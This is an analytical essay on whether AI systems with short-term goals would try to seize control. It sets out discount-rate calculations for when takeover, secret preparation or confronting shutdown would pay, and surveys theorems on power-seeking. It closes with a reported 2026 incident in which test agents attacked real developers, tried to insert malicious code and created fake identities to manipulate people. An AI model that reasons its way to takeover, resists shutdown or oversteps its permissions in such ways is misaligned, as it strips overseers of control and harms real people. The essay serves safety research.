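The limits that people describe and teach in words could carry over to a model most easily. Human writing is full of norms about stopping, such as leaving office when a term ends or asking before spending someone else's money. It also describes the motives that make people care about the near future, such as wanting a friend's approval today. A model could learn these norms and motives as parts of a character, along with ambition and a desire for revenge.

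AI systems might pick up some human limits without the original causes of those limits. Amodei lists laziness among the behaviours researchers have seen in AI systems, although models don't get tired. The habit may come from human writing, or training may have produced it in some other way. Either way, customers complain about laziness, so developers have a good reason to train it out. They have much less commercial reason to preserve any reluctance to take on more power, or to notice if it disappears.

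Hunger and fatigue have no obvious counterpart in a model. A model can write convincingly about being tired at midnight, but its work is no worse at that hour. People often give up long projects partly because they are exhausted or short of money, and a model that had acquired their ambition without these pressures would keep going.

Models also do not age, though this may affect their power more than their goals. The risk of death explains little of people's impatience, and people also pursue aims they will not live to see achieved. Mao, for example, was 67 when he said that building socialism should take half a century. But death stops people from gathering power for ever and forces rulers to hand it over. Mowshowitz counts ageing, death and the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time among the reasons that humans have kept any balance of power.

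A model also would not necessarily inherit the differences between people. The few people who will work for decades to gain power have to recruit others who mostly want something else. But a developer can run millions of copies of one model, and if the model's persona has a long time horizon, every copy could have the same horizon.

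## Whether an AI with short-term goals would try to take control

A model might try to take control even if every copy of it has goals that reach only a few years ahead. Taking control here means gaining so much power that people could no longer stop or correct the model. Whether it would try depends partly on how long a takeover would take and how likely it would be to succeed.

In August 2022, Grace argued that an agent has reason to remake the world only if it cares enough about distant outcomes relative to near ones. If AI systems mostly lack such long-term goals, the future could look much like the present, with agents working on near-term problems rather than vast long-term schemes. She called this "cleverer short-termism". She presented it as a gap in the argument for AI risk but did not claim it proved that AI would be safe, since long-term goals might still arise by accident.

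Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied that people do have some goals that extend more than a hundred years ahead, and would try to build AI systems with equally long time horizons. But they put more weight on the argument that if an AI system could take over the world within a year, doing so might well be the most natural way to achieve its goals for the next few years. They thought the system would probably need less than a year.

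So the two sides disagree less about human goals than about how quickly an AI could take control. An agent whose goal is three years away has no reason to begin a takeover that needs thirty years, but it may have a good reason to begin one that needs a month.

Grace had reason to expect a slow contest. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to what other people have discovered and built. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any human would likewise be one contributor among many. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

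Jenner and Treutlein did not need to dispute this for a system slightly above human level, because their claim was about where development leads. They argued that people will keep wanting harder things done, such as preventing all disease or winning an election against an opponent who also has powerful AI, so developers will keep building more capable systems until one can overpower humanity. Comparing an AI to a single clever person also works less well when a developer runs many copies of a model together, and Grace accepts that a large group of AI systems could make much faster progress than one.

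### People with short-term AI on their side

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman thought that by the time a dangerous AI system with long-term goals exists, people will have powerful AI systems with short-term goals to help them. The conflict would then be between that system and people aided by AI, rather than between humans and machines. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

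Barak and Edelman expect the human-led firm to keep up because the distant future is hard to predict. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules of thumb over a few days, but their advantage disappears over longer periods. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps a lot in designing a bridge and much less in choosing a strategy for the next decade. As evidence, they cite army entrance tests of Swedish men, in which future engineers, lawyers and doctors tended to score higher than future chief executives and politicians.

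The Swedish scores are weak evidence. Boards choose chief executives partly for charisma and contacts, and as one reader of the essay pointed out, selecting for several qualities at once lowers the average of each. So intelligence could still be a large advantage in the job. The scores also come only from Swedish men, so they don't cover minds far beyond the human range.

A more serious problem is that a takeover might not need a long-term strategy. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest in short-term work, which they say includes hacking and engineering. Those are the skills an AI system would need to take control quickly. Another reader argued that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term planning would choose a short plan that used the skills it did have, such as breaking into as many computers as possible.

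Barak and Edelman write that systems with short-term goals cannot, by design, have the goal of taking over the world. But they call a goal long-term if it needs planning on roughly the scale of a world takeover, so their claim is nearly true by definition. It doesn't rule out a system taking control to achieve a goal set for next month.

The essay is more persuasive about defence. People could use AI with short-term goals to write software mathematically proven to be secure, which would block many attacks by machines and criminals. This would lower a hostile AI system's chance of success without changing its goals.

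### When seizing control would pay

A simple calculation shows how speed, patience and the chance of success affect whether an AI system would try to take control. Suppose the system expects a steady flow of whatever it values, and discounts the future exponentially at a rate of r per year. It can instead try to seize control, which takes T years, during which it gets nothing. The attempt has probability p of success. If it succeeds, the flow is m times as large from then on. If it fails, the system never gets anything again.

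A flow that starts in T years is worth e^(−rT) times as much as the same flow starting now. Seizing control therefore pays if:

p × m × e^(−rT) > 1

At a discount rate of 0.2 a year, an outcome five years away has 37% of its full weight, and one ten years away has 14%. If seizing control is certain to succeed and takes one year, it is worthwhile for the AI as long as m is more than 1.22. If it takes ten years, m must be more than 7.4.

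The table shows the smallest gain that would make a takeover worthwhile if it were certain to succeed, at three discount rates. The lowest is 2.6% a year, which Giglio and colleagues estimated from leasehold prices. The highest is 1.3% a day, the initial rate at which Kirby's control group discounted money, held constant here.

| Discount rate | One-week takeover | One-month takeover | One-year takeover | Ten-year takeover |
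|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 20% a year | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| 1.3% a day | 1.10 | 1.48 | 115 | over a trillion |

An agent with the highest discount rate is far more short-sighted than most people are about anything important. It would never begin a ten-year takeover, and it would begin a one-year takeover only if success gave it more than 115 times what it would otherwise get. But it would spend a week on a takeover that was certain to succeed for a gain of just over 10%.

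This is why the speed of AI matters. If a plan would take human conspirators ten years and an AI system one, the gain required at a discount rate of 20% a year would fall from 7.4 to 1.22. Not every step would speed up equally. An AI system may write software in an hour that takes a person a week, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for officials to trust it.

The chance of success matters even more in a fast takeover. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a one-year attempt with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if m is above 2.4. With a 10% chance, m must be above 12, and with a 1% chance, it must be above 122. Halving the chance of success deters the system as much as adding three and a half years to the attempt.

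How much a system could gain by taking control depends on its goal. A system with a modest goal is more dangerous when it is failing, because it then has more to gain. Suppose it cares only about its score on a task. If it expects to get 95% of the maximum honestly, control could raise its score by a factor of 1.05 at most, so even an instant takeover would need a better than 95% chance of success to be worth attempting. If it expects only 5% of the maximum, control could multiply its score by up to 20, and a chance of just over 5% would be enough.

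A system might also have a deadline instead of a discount rate. If it cares equally about every day until a date H years away, and not at all about anything later, seizing control pays if:

p × m × (1 − T/H) > 1

If the system has three years left and a takeover is certain to succeed but takes one year, m must be above 1.5 for the takeover to be worthwhile. This is close to the situation Jenner and Treutlein had in mind. If the system has one year left and the takeover takes eleven months, m must be above 12. A takeover that lasts until the deadline or beyond is never worthwhile.

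### Preparing in secret

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the system gets nothing during the attempt. A dishonest employee still draws her salary while she plans a theft. If an AI system can also keep getting what it normally gets until the attempt succeeds or fails, the attempt is worthwhile whenever p × m is more than 1. The discount rate then doesn't matter, because any loss would begin at the same time as any gain.

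Secret preparation usually costs something. If it uses up a share c of the system's normal flow, the condition is:

p × m > 1 + c × (e^(rT) − 1)

At a discount rate of 20% a year, ten years of preparation that took up a tenth of the flow would require p × m to be above 1.64, compared with 7.4 if the system had to give up the whole flow in the meantime. Steep discounting therefore protects people much less from a system that can prepare while giving up little. Extreme discounting still protects them, because an agent that discounted at 1.3% a day would not spend a millionth of its effort on a prize ten years away unless the prize was astronomically large.

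Good monitoring makes a takeover attempt less likely to succeed. It also forces the system to put more effort into hiding, so the system's patience once again affects whether it would try.

### Seizing control to avoid shutdown

Taking control could benefit an AI system even if its rate of reward stayed the same, because people could no longer shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this case. At each time step, an AI system earns a fixed reward and faces a constant risk that people will shut it down permanently. It can choose to confront them, giving up one step's reward to remove that risk for ever.

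As in the village example, a discount factor measures patience, here from one step to the next. If the risk of shutdown at each step is s, and confrontation has no further cost, confrontation pays when the discount factor is above:

(1 − √s) / (1 − s)

At a 1% risk of shutdown, fighting is worthwhile for a system with a discount factor above about 0.91, and at a 10% risk the threshold falls to 0.76. So the more readily people shut a system down, the less patient it has to be for fighting them to be worthwhile. An insecure ruler has the same incentive. A very short-sighted system, with a discount factor of 0.5, would not fight even if it had a 50% chance of shutdown at every step.

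A discount factor of 0.91 can be patient or impatient, depending on how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, the system values a reward about 9% less for each year of delay, as a fairly patient investor might. If a step is a day, the reward loses about 9% of its value each day, which is seven times the discount rate of Kirby's control group. But then the takeover also has to finish within a day, and the risk of shutdown has to be 1% a day.

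Saklakov's result depends heavily on his assumption that confrontation always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, a system's expected reward is worth about 50 steps if it cooperates and 99 if it takes over, which is a large incentive. But if a failed attempt left the system with nothing, taking over would have the higher expected reward only if the chance of success were better than 51%.

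### Theorems about power and patience

These calculations assume that the system's goal and options are known. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers what agents would tend to do across a huge range of possible goals. It defines an agent's power as how well the agent could do, on average, across those goals. An agent's power depends on its discount rate, so the same position can give a short-sighted agent more power than a patient one.

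In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a shutdown-like state that it can never leave. Each room has two spots. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one and has to leave the other after a single step. If the reward at each spot is a random number between 0 and 1, the right-hand room gives a power of 0.67 at every discount rate, and shutdown gives 0.5.

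The left-hand room is worth 0.67 to an agent that cares only about its next step, because it can reach either spot in one move. The figure falls to 0.58 for an agent that barely discounts the future, because that agent also counts the steps when it has to leave the better spot, which is every other step. Concern for the future makes the extra freedom of the right-hand room valuable.

Some of these theorems hold at every discount rate, but they require symmetries that few environments have. The theorems that apply more widely, including the one on avoiding shutdown, are about agents that do not discount future rewards and care only about their long-run average reward. This gives Grace some support, because the argument for power-seeking applies to fewer environments when the agent is short-sighted, but it does not prove that short-sighted agents are safe.

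Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the theory to agents that do not choose perfectly. He also showed that the tendency to seek power becomes more common as the power at stake grows.

Thorstad objects that counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can move around freely but never leave. Since Dreamland offers more options than either room, the same theorem implies that most goals would lead the agent there. Developers could then neutralise a dangerous agent by giving it a Dreamland to enter. If a sophisticated agent would instead see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, then the number of options does not determine its choice.

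In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that most agents have reason to want power, but says it often fails to predict what they will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 25% and leave each of the others at about 8%. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one will rule that one out, while an agent that wants only one outcome will raise its probability. So we can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

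Near-absolute power avoids this difficulty, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty could get what it wanted, whatever that was. Tarsney thinks such power would tempt most agents unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very large downsides. But he thinks the general usefulness of power is relatively weak evidence of how AI agents will behave in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and those who seek it run great risks.

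Tarsney's model contains final outcomes but no explicit delays, so his argument covers short-sighted agents only if they can win power quickly.

Carlsmith argues in an essay that an AI system would seek power only if it had an "adequate time horizon", long enough both to gain the power and to use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into other computers for extra processing power, even though that would help. He expects large-scale power-seeking to need a decent amount of patience, and he thinks many of the tasks people want AI to do are too short to encourage it.

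Some tasks take longer, such as helping a company grow over the next five years. Carlsmith also warns that an apparently safe goal could give a model an unlimited time horizon. A model trained to be harmless might take this to mean minimising harm even in the distant future.

### Why an agent may leave useful power alone

An agent with enough time may still decide against seizing power. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and take about $10 million. She thinks she has only a 50% chance of getting away with it, and even if she succeeds, she would have to leave her normal life and live abroad under another name.

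Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears prison. The takeover calculation leaves out some of these factors. It counts failure as getting nothing, but prison is worse than nothing. An AI system that feared a particular consequence of failure would need a higher chance of success to attempt a takeover than the formula suggests.

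Thorstad's main point is that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power is useful, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks most people would find world domination rather unappealing even if they could have it. For such a person m is less than 1, and a takeover wouldn't be worthwhile however fast or likely to succeed it was.

Carlsmith argues that scruples might not stop a very powerful system from taking control. If the system could take over easily in many different ways, it could probably find one that its scruples allowed, and even a mild preference for being in control might then lead it to take over. This argument is good if the system objects only to certain methods, such as lying, but much weaker if it objects to ruling over people at all, because every route ends with it ruling over people.

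### What restrains people besides short aims

Hardly anyone tries to take over the world, but this is weak evidence that short time horizons prevent people from trying, because the low odds of success are enough to explain it. Suppose a woman has one chance in ten million of succeeding. Even if she did not discount the future at all, control would have to be worth more than ten million times as much to her as her present life for an attempt to make sense. She would not try even if she cared deeply about the year 3000.

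The odds are so poor largely because people are roughly equal. Nobody is strong or clever enough to overpower everyone else, so anyone who wants to rule needs many helpers, any of whom could betray the plan. In the discussion below Jenner and Treutlein's reply, one commenter observed that modern weapons have made each soldier far more deadly, yet no single soldier can capture even a small city. Coups require soldiers to trust people who are breaking their own promises, and many fail for that reason. The same commenter noted that the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with only 168 soldiers, which suggests that a large advantage can greatly change the odds.

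An AI system could lack this restraint. It might be far more capable than any person, and its helpers could be copies of itself that share its goals. Copies might still disagree or fail to coordinate, especially if they had to work in secret. But they would have less reason to betray one another than human conspirators do.

People also depend on one another. A dictator needs farmers, doctors and guards, so he would harm himself by destroying everyone who might oppose him. Grace expects AI systems to depend on society as well, at least at first. If an AI system's earnings go to its owner and it has no legal rights, it can't build up a fortune as a person can. It may be at a disadvantage compared with a human of the same ability, since employers have good reason to distrust a worker whose values they can't check.

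That dependence would shrink if people gave AI systems control of power stations, factories and the repair of their own hardware.

Carlsmith points out that society does not rely on people being trustworthy with unlimited power. It makes crime difficult and teaches children that crime is wrong. Crime would not be difficult for an AI system with a large enough advantage, so the system's behaviour would depend on what it had learned about right and wrong. Weakness and the need for other people keep most would-be tyrants from trying to take control, and a human time horizon would not give an AI system those limits.

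### Agents that attacked strangers during a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

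eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* puts the number at 19 actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the models created fake online identities to manipulate people. The project's developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

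The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking, and it had not told them to stay off the internet. Axios reported in August that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional test.

This uncertainty matters because an agent that attacks a character in an exercise has done nothing sinister. The case for an innocent mistake was better in three other incidents, which Anthropic reported on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude models broke into real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured test gave them internet access. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation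 without internet access.

AISI allowed internet access deliberately, so a misconfiguration doesn't explain the attacks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 tried to attack the software project. The more firmly an agent believed the exercise was fictional, the less its attacks show about how it would treat real people.

If the agents knew their targets were real, the incident is good evidence that agents on short tasks can treat strangers ruthlessly. An agent that cares only about finishing its challenge has no reason to worry about an investigation the next month, so it would behave much like a ruler who plunders a village because he expects to lose it.

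AISI had set the agents a challenge, and the attacks make sense as attempts to solve it, so the incident is not evidence of a bid for lasting control. An agent that wanted lasting power would have had a reason to keep secret access to other computers for use after the challenge, even if this did not improve its result. The attacks do not rule out such a motive, because a test built around solving a challenge gives an agent little reason to reveal what it would do afterwards.

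If an agent gave up something on its current task to gain power it could use only later, that would be clear evidence of a bid for lasting control. Researchers could test for this by offering agents a choice between a higher score now and continued access to a computer after the task ends. By varying how long an agent would have to wait before the access became useful, they could measure its goal horizon from its choices rather than from its answers to questions about money.
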